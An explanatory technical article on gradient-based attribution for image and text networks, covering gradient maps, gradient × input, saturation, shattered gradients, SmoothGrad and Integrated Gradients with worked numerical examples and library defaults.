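# Gradient-based attribution for neural networks on images and text: Integrated Gradients and related methods

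## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to parts of the input?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain single predictions of neural networks. A trained network turns an image or a text into numbers, one of which might measure how strongly the network classifies a photograph as a cat. Attribution methods divide the credit for that number among the parts of the input, giving each pixel or word a score. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from the derivatives of the number with respect to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best known of them, Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

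The *target score* is the number we want to explain. A *feature* is a unit of the input that receives its own score, such as a pixel, a single colour value, a word or piece of a word (a *token*), or a whole region. An *attribution* is the list of all the feature scores for one prediction. In symbols, the network is a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a single number, the target score $F(x)$. The attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

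The restriction to one prediction matters because the same feature can affect different predictions in opposite ways. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) examines a classifier that separates the iris species *versicolor* from two others. The classifier relied mostly on petal size, but *setosa* flowers differ from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *virginica* flowers in having larger ones. A ranking of features for the whole data set would put petal size at the top without showing this difference.

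An iris in that data set has four named measurements. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, and hardly any of them mean anything alone. The pixel at a given position may be part of an ear in one photograph and of wallpaper in the next. Neighbouring pixels also depend heavily on each other. Removing one barely changes the score, because the pixels around it still show what was there, even though the ear as a whole may decide the prediction. Texts have fewer features, but a word like "not" means little without the words around it.

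Attribution also poses an arithmetical problem, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. One prediction gives only one equation, but every feature's score is an unknown, so infinitely many lists of scores satisfy it. Every method therefore needs a further assumption to choose one.

### The forward pass, the gradient and the backward pass

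A network computes its output in a *forward pass*. The input values enter the first layer, each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer outputs the scores. The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the target score changes as each input value changes slightly. The *backward pass* computes the gradient by starting at the output and multiplying local rates of change layer by layer back to the input.

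A toy network with two inputs and one hidden unit illustrates this. The hidden unit is $h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$ and the score is $S = 3h$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the forward pass gives $h = 1$ and $S = 3$. In the backward pass, $S$ changes by 3 for each unit of $h$, and $h$ changes by 2 for each unit of $x_1$ and by −1 for each unit of $x_2$. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient $(6, -3)$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.06. Real networks have many more such steps, but a single backward pass still computes the derivatives for all 150,528 inputs. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the input.

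Text needs one more step because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A language model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that represents it. Those numbers can change slightly, so gradients can be computed with respect to them. A token's score combines the attribution values for all the numbers in its vector, for instance by adding them.

### Logits and probabilities

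The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, the *logit*. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Language models do the same, treating each token in their vocabulary as a class. The target score can be either the logit or the probability, and the choice can reverse an attribution.

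Suppose a three-class network assigns a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that three patches of the photograph affect the logits as follows, per unit of patch strength.

| Patch | Effect on the logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Gradient of the cat logit | Gradient of the cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +1, +1, +1 | 1.0 | 0 |
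| Slit pupil | +0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Windowsill | 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. Fur raises the cat logit most, but it raises the others just as much and so leaves the probabilities where they were. The windowsill does nothing for the cat logit; it counts against dog, the only serious rival. The last column follows from the derivative of softmax, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out and which one can rearrange as

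$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i p_i \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \right).$$

A feature has a positive probability gradient only if increasing it raises the target logit relative to a weighted average of the other logits, where more probable classes get more weight.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a strong case against using logits for attribution. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged on every image, but it shifts each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, which can be anything. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have entirely different logit heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret concede that the logit gradients of ordinary trained networks still look orderly,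 and they treat this as something that needs explaining.

The usual reason for preferring logits goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which describes generating artificial images that maximise a class's score. The paper uses the logit rather than the probability because an image can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Someone who asks what in the picture looks like a cat has a similar reason to want the fur included, but someone who asks why the network chose cat over dog does not.

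Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) show how much this matters on real networks. Their *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* repeated a 2022 study of bird photographs. Among other methods, they used Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image through one of the network's late layers, and they picked photographs on which the second most likely species still had a probability above 0.1. The logit heatmaps for the two leading species looked much alike, while the probability heatmaps were almost complementary. They then kept only the regions marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred the others. The runner-up's average share of the two leading species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit heatmaps and to 0.759 with the probability heatmaps. This measure is itself a probability, so it somewhat favours the probability heatmaps by construction, but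 the logit heatmaps were still clearly a poor guide to why the network chose one species over another.

Papers disagree about whether to attribute the logit or the probability. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because its probability gradients tend to vanish when the network is nearly certain, and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes the opposite choice in both cases and reports that the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, whereas the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit. A third option is to explain the difference between two logits, such as cat minus dog, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does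 for learned concepts instead of pixels. This removes anything common to all the logits and makes the comparison class explicit. It seems the best choice when there is one obvious rival class, though it doesn't cover the other classes.

### Baselines, off-distribution inputs and removal tests

Saying that the ear contributed to the score implies a comparison, presumably with the same picture without the ear. But an image network can't process a missing pixel, because every position must hold some value. The comparison therefore needs a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and all-zero embeddings for text. A black image could be a real photograph, but the zero vector doesn't correspond to any word. They defend using it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors,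 which makes zero the extreme case of an unimportant word.

An attribution is relative to a baseline, so two baselines can give different attributions that are both correct. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the score is $x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, changing either feature alone leaves the score at 0, and Integrated Gradients attributes $1/2$ to each. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, only $x_2$ differs from the input, so it receives the full attribution of 1.

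Now suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the training data, as neighbouring pixels nearly are. Then $(1, 0)$ is an *off-distribution input*, one unlike any training example. The network will still return a score for it, but training did not constrain that score.

This difficulty also affects the most direct check on an attribution, which is to remove features. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which covers parts of an image and tracks how the classifier's output changes. A *deletion test* does this systematically, removing features in order from highest attribution to lowest, for example by painting pixels grey, and recording the target score after each step. The score should fall fast if the attribution picked out the right features. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features with the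 highest attribution first. The score should then rise fast, again if the attribution picked out the right features.

Both tests aim to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an attribution matches what the model uses, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like a photograph with a few thousand grey pixels in training. They could think of no empirical test that separated this effect from a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that experimenters should record the probability or the accuracy during deletion instead of the logit, because the logit also reflects changes common to all classes.

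### From scores to a heatmap

People usually view the scores as a *heatmap*, a picture in which colour or brightness shows each pixel's score. Making one requires several decisions.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so each pixel gets three scores. Adding them keeps the sign but lets opposite contributions cancel. For example, scores of +0.6 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue add up to 0.1. Simonyan and colleagues instead took the largest absolute value, here 0.6, which makes the same pixel look much more important.

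Absolute values show where the input matters but not whether it counts for or against the prediction, which is sometimes the main finding. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted both edge and interior. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative regions altogether. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes the next steps as normalising the coarse map, enlarging it to the size of the image and laying it over the photograph.

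The last steps are clipping and scaling. A few extreme pixels can make all the others look nearly black, so practitioners commonly cap scores at a high percentile and then stretch the rest to fill the colour range. If each heatmap is scaled separately, strong and weak attributions end up equally bright, so brightness can't be compared between heatmaps. Another display multiplies the photograph by the scores, which looks convincing partly because the photograph remains visible.

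These choices can make comparisons between studies unreliable. Eriksson and colleagues closely reproduced the numerical results of the 2022 study, but their heatmaps had far larger negative areas than the published ones. They suspected that the heatmaps had been drawn differently, but could not confirm it because the original paper did not describe the procedure.

### A small change here, or the difference from absence

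Even after the target score, baseline and display have been chosen, "how much did this pixel matter?" can mean two things. It can mean how the score would change if the pixel were changed slightly in the given image, or how much the pixel contributes to the score compared with its absence. People easily confuse the two, but they differ even in a linear model.

Let the score be $4x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. A small change in $x_1$ moves the score four times as much as an equal change in $x_2$, but compared with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ has contributed 0.4 and $x_2$ has contributed 0.9. Simonyan and colleagues, introducing their method with a linear model, measure importance by the size of the coefficients, which ranks $x_1$ first. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the practice of multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, which ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings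 are valid, because the first shows which pixels to alter in order to shift the prediction and the second accounts for the score that the network gave. A pixel that is already black may have a large effect if changed, even though it has contributed nothing relative to a black baseline.

Researchers first measured how a prediction responds to small changes in the input, and later compared it with the prediction for a baseline that represents the input's absence. In a 2010 journal paper, Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability, and tried it on flowers, handwritten digits and the toxicity of chemical compounds. They noted that the gradient becomes zero wherever the probability is flat. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using the class score instead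 of the probability and one backward pass per map. By 2016 other researchers were arguing that attribution needs a reference to compare against, and in 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues included the baseline in their definition of attribution. Their method, Integrated Gradients, makes the comparison using only gradients, by adding up the responses to many small changes between the baseline and the input.

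## What does a single gradient show, and where does it mislead?

Integrated Gradients adds up many gradients, but the earliest heatmaps of deep networks used just one, taken at the input. That single gradient can mislead people who treat it as an explanation of the whole score.

### From a Taylor expansion to gradient × input

Adding small amounts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ to the input values changes the target score by approximately

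$$F(x + \delta) - F(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with a linear function that has the same value and slopes at $x$. Wang and colleagues explain that Simonyan and colleagues based their heatmaps on this expansion, treating the derivatives as the coefficients of a model that holds only near one photograph. A *gradient map* displays these derivatives, often as absolute values.

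Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of lecture slides, use the same expansion to estimate the effect of removing the features, which is a much larger change. Setting $\delta = -x$ takes every input value to zero, and rearranging gives

$$F(x) - F(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

*Gradient × input* takes the terms of this sum as the attribution, so that $a_i = x_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. For a baseline $x'$ other than zero, $x_i - x'_i$ replaces $x_i$.

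In a linear model the approximation is exact. If $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so the attribution is $w_i x_i$, which is that feature's term in the model. The attributions add up to $F(x) - b$, or $F(x) - F(0)$. Attributions satisfy *completeness* when they sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. In the earlier example $4x_1 + x_2$, gradient × input reproduces the two contributions relative to zero.

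For nonlinear models, gradient × input attributions generally don't add up to the change in the score. For the score $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, both derivatives are 1, so each feature receives 1 and the total is 2, although the score has risen only from 0 to 1. Each derivative holds the other feature at its full value, so the method counts the joint effect twice. Thresholds also cause errors. The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ has slope 1 at $x = 2$, so gradient × input gives 2 for an actual rise of 1, because it applies that slope to the whole interval from 0.

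The attributions do add up to the score for one class of nonlinear networks, those built from units like $\max(0, z)$ with no constant terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays the same along the straight line from zero to the input. For example, the toy network of the previous section has a gradient of $(6, -3)$ at $(1, 1)$, which gives attributions of 6 and −3 that add up to its score of 3. However, most practical networks have constant terms.

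Multiplying the gradient by the input also hides some pixels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format encodes black as 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of 0, even if the ball determines the prediction. This is consistent with a black baseline, but users would hardly expect it. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the heatmap.

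### Saturation

A score often levels off once the evidence for a class is strong. This is *saturation*, and it can reduce the gradient to zero for the very feature that produced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0, z)$ that many networks apply in their hidden layers. When $x$ is below 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $1-x$, so $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1. When $x$ is above 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so $f(x)$ stays at 1 and the slope is 0.

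Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$, the only feature that changes, goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient × input is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though $x$ caused the whole change. This violates a basic requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call *sensitivity*. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Integrated Gradients in essence satisfies this requirement by using the average slope between 0 and 2, which is $1/2$, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 to get 1, the full change in output.

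The gradient of 0 correctly shows that a small change to $x$ at 2 has no effect on the score, but it doesn't measure how much $x$ contributed. This can make a heatmap misleading when there are several features. Suppose the score is $f(x_1) + 0.01 x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. The first feature has contributed 1 of the 1.01 points, but the gradient is $(0, 0.01)$. After the usual scaling, a heatmap would show the second feature at full brightness and the first not at all. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients of real image networks also tend to highlight irrelevant features.

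Saturation of the final probability harms the map less than saturation inside the network. In a two-class network, the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, but it shrinks every pixel's score by the same proportion, so a rescaled heatmap looks the same. Saturation inside the network affects only some features, so it can change their ranking.

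### Why gradient maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps of image networks often look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that these scattered pixels might matter to the network, but they suspected that the derivatives fluctuate under changes to the image too small to be meaningful. To illustrate this, they gradually added a small random perturbation to a photograph and plotted the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the derivatives changed substantially relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

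Such jumps can occur in ReLU networks because each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function with a constant gradient. The network therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own gradient. The score is continuous at the boundary between regions, but the gradient can jump. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

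In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They built untrained networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivatives resembled a random walk, in which each value is close to the previous one. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours. They call these noise-like gradients *shattered gradients*.

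The explanation involves counting routes through the network. A derivative is a sum over all routes from input to output, and a route contributes the product of its weights only if every unit along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that any two inputs both activate a quarter of them. At each layer, a route that is active for one input then has a one in two chance of staying active for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

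*Residual networks* add the input of a layer, or of a small group of layers, to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. This alone slows the decay to $(3/4)^L$. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, slows it to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. Scaling down each layer's contribution also helps preserve the correlation. For a 100-layer residual network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network multiplies those contributions by 0.1, but only 0.1 if it leaves them at full size. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Similarities between the gradients of different photographs quickly disappeared with depth in the plain networks but were still visible in the 50-layer residual network.

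These results are less direct evidence for the usual explanation of noisy heatmaps than many citations suggest. Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed untrained networks and expected shattering to decrease during training. The formula $1/2^L$ also applies to pairs of inputs that activate largely different units, whereas two nearly identical photographs should activate mostly the same ones. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still lists shattering that increases with depth among the causes of irregular gradients in trained networks.

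More recent experiments on trained networks suggest that the graininess comes from the shape of the ReLU instead. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) compares convolutional networks that differ only in how sharply their ReLUs bend at zero. It measures the fine detail in each gradient map by its *expected frequency*, which is higher for grainier maps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a smoother bend reduced the average expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202. Changing the depth had little effect. This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, which concerns correlation between inputs rather than graininess within one map, but it makes depth a doubtful explanation for the graininess that users see.

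Other components also add noise. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the entire gradient to that position and nothing to the rest. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies this as a primary source of checkerboard patterns. Fine detail in the gradient increased sharply at max-pooling operations between the blocks of a residual network, and replacing them with average-pooling made a clear difference. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) trace similar patterns to convolutions that shrink the image. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proposes instead that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass, so those features keep non-zero gradients. The random starting weights also matter. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) studies their effect by comparing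 the gradients of individual small residual networks (ResNet18) with the mean gradient of 50 of them.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image networks, also have residual connections. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) says these connections reduce shattering, but relies on the 2017 result for this. Mehrpanah and colleagues did measure the gradient maps of a trained vision transformer, ViT-B16, and found an expected frequency of 0.222 on ImageNet, against 0.263 for ResNet50, a residual network. ViT-B16 uses a smoother activation function than the ReLU, but comparing transformers with and without ReLUs suggested that the architecture accounted for more of the difference in behaviour than the activation function.

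A less grainy gradient can still be hard to interpret. Transformers multiply their inputs by weights that they compute from those same inputs. In the simplest case the output is $a(x)\,x$, and its derivative is

$$a(x) + a'(x)\,x.$$

The first term is the weight that the network applied to the input, and the second reflects how that weight would change with the input. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the second term is zero. *DAVE* (2026) separates the two terms in vision transformers and discards the second. *LibraGrad* (2024) argues that several transformer components unbalance the flow of gradients and make attributions unfaithful. The part that these methods discard or rebalance belongs to the network's true response to a small change in the input, so the corrected map no longer measures that response.

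### SmoothGrad

If the gradient fluctuates from point to point, an average over nearby points may be more informative. Smilkov and colleagues turned this idea into *SmoothGrad*, which works as follows:

1. Make $n$ copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each copy, keeping the same target score.
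3. Average the $n$ gradients.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. These are still the usual settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5 to 20% and about 50 samples, and Myana and colleagues use 10% and 50 samples. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error at 50 samples would take 200.

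Averaging over 50 samples takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. Averaging can also smooth other gradient methods, but this multiplies the number of passes, so Integrated Gradients with 200 steps would need 10,000. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, report a speed-up of more than 100 times from a method that breaks the expected gradient down across the network instead of relying on noisy copies of the whole input. The noise level is harder to settle because, as Smilkov and colleagues found, the best value differs between images. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, also show that the noise can push input values outside their valid range. For example, a black pixel becomes darker than black in half the copies, and such invalid values add noise to the result.

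Averaging gradients over noisy inputs removes the effect of small, rapid ripples in the score, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $F(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$, a straight line with a tiny ripple. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and hides the overall slope of 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ multiplies the ripple's part of the derivative by $e^{-50}$ and leaves the slope of 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations and adding noise suppresses them.

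The averaged gradient is also the exact gradient of another function. Because the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla F(x + \varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \varepsilon)\right].$$

SmoothGrad estimates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's average score over noisy versions of the picture. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) relates the gradient of this average to LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near a given input.

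Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the fluctuations matter. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that graininess reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, so SmoothGrad explains a smoother substitute for the network. They call the difference between the network's gradient and the substitute's the *explanation gap* and estimate it by the change in expected frequency, which was 0.104 for their ReLU network on Imagenette, 0.017 for ResNet50 and 0.001 for ViT-B16. But the measure assumes the raw gradient is correct, and by that standard the swings between −9 and 11 in the example above would be the right answer. The slope of 1 is surely more useful to someone who wants to know what happens when a pixel changes visibly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* treats it as an open question whether the noise in such maps reflects anything the model learned.

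Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. The resulting maps describe the model actually in use, but this approach can't explain a model already trained without the noise.

The evidence that SmoothGrad gives better attributions is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on uniform backgrounds. Such judgments cannot show whether a map depends on what the network learned. Other researchers test this by randomising the weights. In Myana and colleagues' insertion tests, SmoothGrad scored lowest of six methods on all six networks in the main comparison. On ResNet101 it scored 0.183, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.395. The comparison did not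 include the plain gradient, so it does not show whether averaging helped. The result may mainly show that sensitivity to small changes is a poor guide to which pixels raise the score when restored.

Averaging does not fix saturation either. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with input 2, noise of 15% of the range from 0 to 2 has a standard deviation of 0.3. The slope is zero unless the noise is below −1, which happens about four times in 10,000. The expected SmoothGrad value is therefore about 0.0004, and a run with 50 samples will almost always return exactly 0.

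## How does Integrated Gradients work?

Unlike SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, including the part where the model's score rises.

### The formula

Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

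$\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline $x'$ to 1 at the input $x$. With a black baseline, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral runs over an interval of length 1, so it equals the average gradient along the line. Multiplying this average by $x_i - x'_i$, the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input, gives the rise in the output due to that feature. The method is therefore gradient × input with the average gradient in place of the gradient at $x$.

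A small network shows how Integrated Gradients differs from gradient × input. Let the score be $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(3, 1)$. At position $\alpha$ the features are $3\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so the outer ReLU receives $2\alpha - 1$ and is active only on the second half of the line. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ on the first half and $(1, -1)$ on the second, which averages to $(1/2, -1/2)$. Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, shows library code returning the same two values. The attributions add up to the score, 1, while gradient × input gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

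### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at position $\alpha$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the attributions. The left-hand side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, so

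$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The score must be continuous, and its gradient may be undefined only at isolated exceptions such as the bend in a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet these conditions. Sensitivity follows because, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, the other features don't change along the path, and the one that does receives the whole difference in score.

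If the baseline's score is close to zero, users can read the attributions as shares of the predicted score. The same derivation works for curved paths, which give attributions with the same total but may divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike.

### Numerical error

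Software usually can't solve the integral exactly, so it computes the gradient at a limited number of points and averages. The 2017 paper divides the line into $m$ equal intervals and uses the right endpoint of each:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Approximating the integral with a sum can give the wrong attribution. For the saturation function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the exact attribution is 1. A five-step sum with right endpoints uses the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. The error comes from the interval between 0.8 and 1.2, where the slope drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$ but the sum applies the slope at 1.2 to the whole interval.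 With left endpoints, the sum applies the slope at 0.8 to that interval instead and gives 1.2.

Four midpoints fall at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slopes at these points average $1/2$, so the estimated attribution is 1. This estimate is exact because the bend lies on the boundary between two intervals. If the input were 3, the exact attribution would still be 1, but four midpoints would give 0.75.

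More points reduce the error. For the saturation function with input 2, the error with $m$ right endpoints is never more than $2/m$. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a general bound for smooth functions. On a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, the error in the sum of the attributions is at most

$$\frac{L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2m},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so no such $L$ exists if the line crosses a jump. The bound still conveys why steep changes in the gradient call for more points.

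In image networks, these changes are concentrated in part of the line. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured how fast the gradients of InceptionV3, an image classifier, change along the line. The gradients changed fastest near $\alpha = 0.1$, which they interpret as the brightness at which the network begins to recognise the image. They placed the points closer together where the gradient changes fastest. With 16 points, this cut the average relative error in the sum from 0.708 to 0.404. With 128 points, it made almost no difference. Moving the points affects only the numerical error, because the exact integral stays the same.

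### The algorithm for an image

To explain one photograph, a program takes these steps:

1. Choose the target score and the baseline. The target class stays fixed for the whole computation, even if a darker version of the photograph scores higher for another class.
2. Build the intermediate images $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the chosen values of $\alpha$.
3. Run the images through the network in batches, with a forward and a backward pass for each, to get the gradient of the target score for every colour value.
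4. Average the gradients over the intermediate images, separately for each colour value.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline at that position.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the gap is too large, repeat with more steps.

TensorFlow's tutorial applies Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a fireboat spraying water, with the image network Inception V1. The target score is the probability of "fireboat", and the baseline is a black image. The program divides the line between the baseline and the photograph into 240 intervals and processes the resulting 241 images in eight batches of up to 32. It uses the *trapezoidal rule*, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. The images don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle a whole batch at once. Batches also limit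 memory use, and a program can reduce it further by keeping a running total of the gradients instead of storing all 36 million values.

The fireboat probability levelled off at about $\alpha = 0.6$ and ended near 40%, so most of the useful gradients came from the darker images. The attributions should add up to about 0.4, minus the small probability the network assigns to "fireboat" for a black image. The resulting heatmap highlights the water cannons and jets more than the boat.

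### How many steps?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference. They recommended checking the sum and adding steps if necessary. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because its score was highly nonlinear. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave 20 to 300 as the typical range.

Current libraries mostly start at 50 steps. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a reference page for the PyTorch library, lists 50 steps and a zero baseline as defaults. On request, the function also reports the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input. Seldon's *integrated gradients*, which documents the Alibi library, also lists a default of 50 steps. Xplique's *integrated gradients* uses 50 in its example, with the trapezoidal rule. Google Cloud recommends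 starting at 50 and increasing the number until the sum is close enough to the change in output, but it accepts no more than 100.

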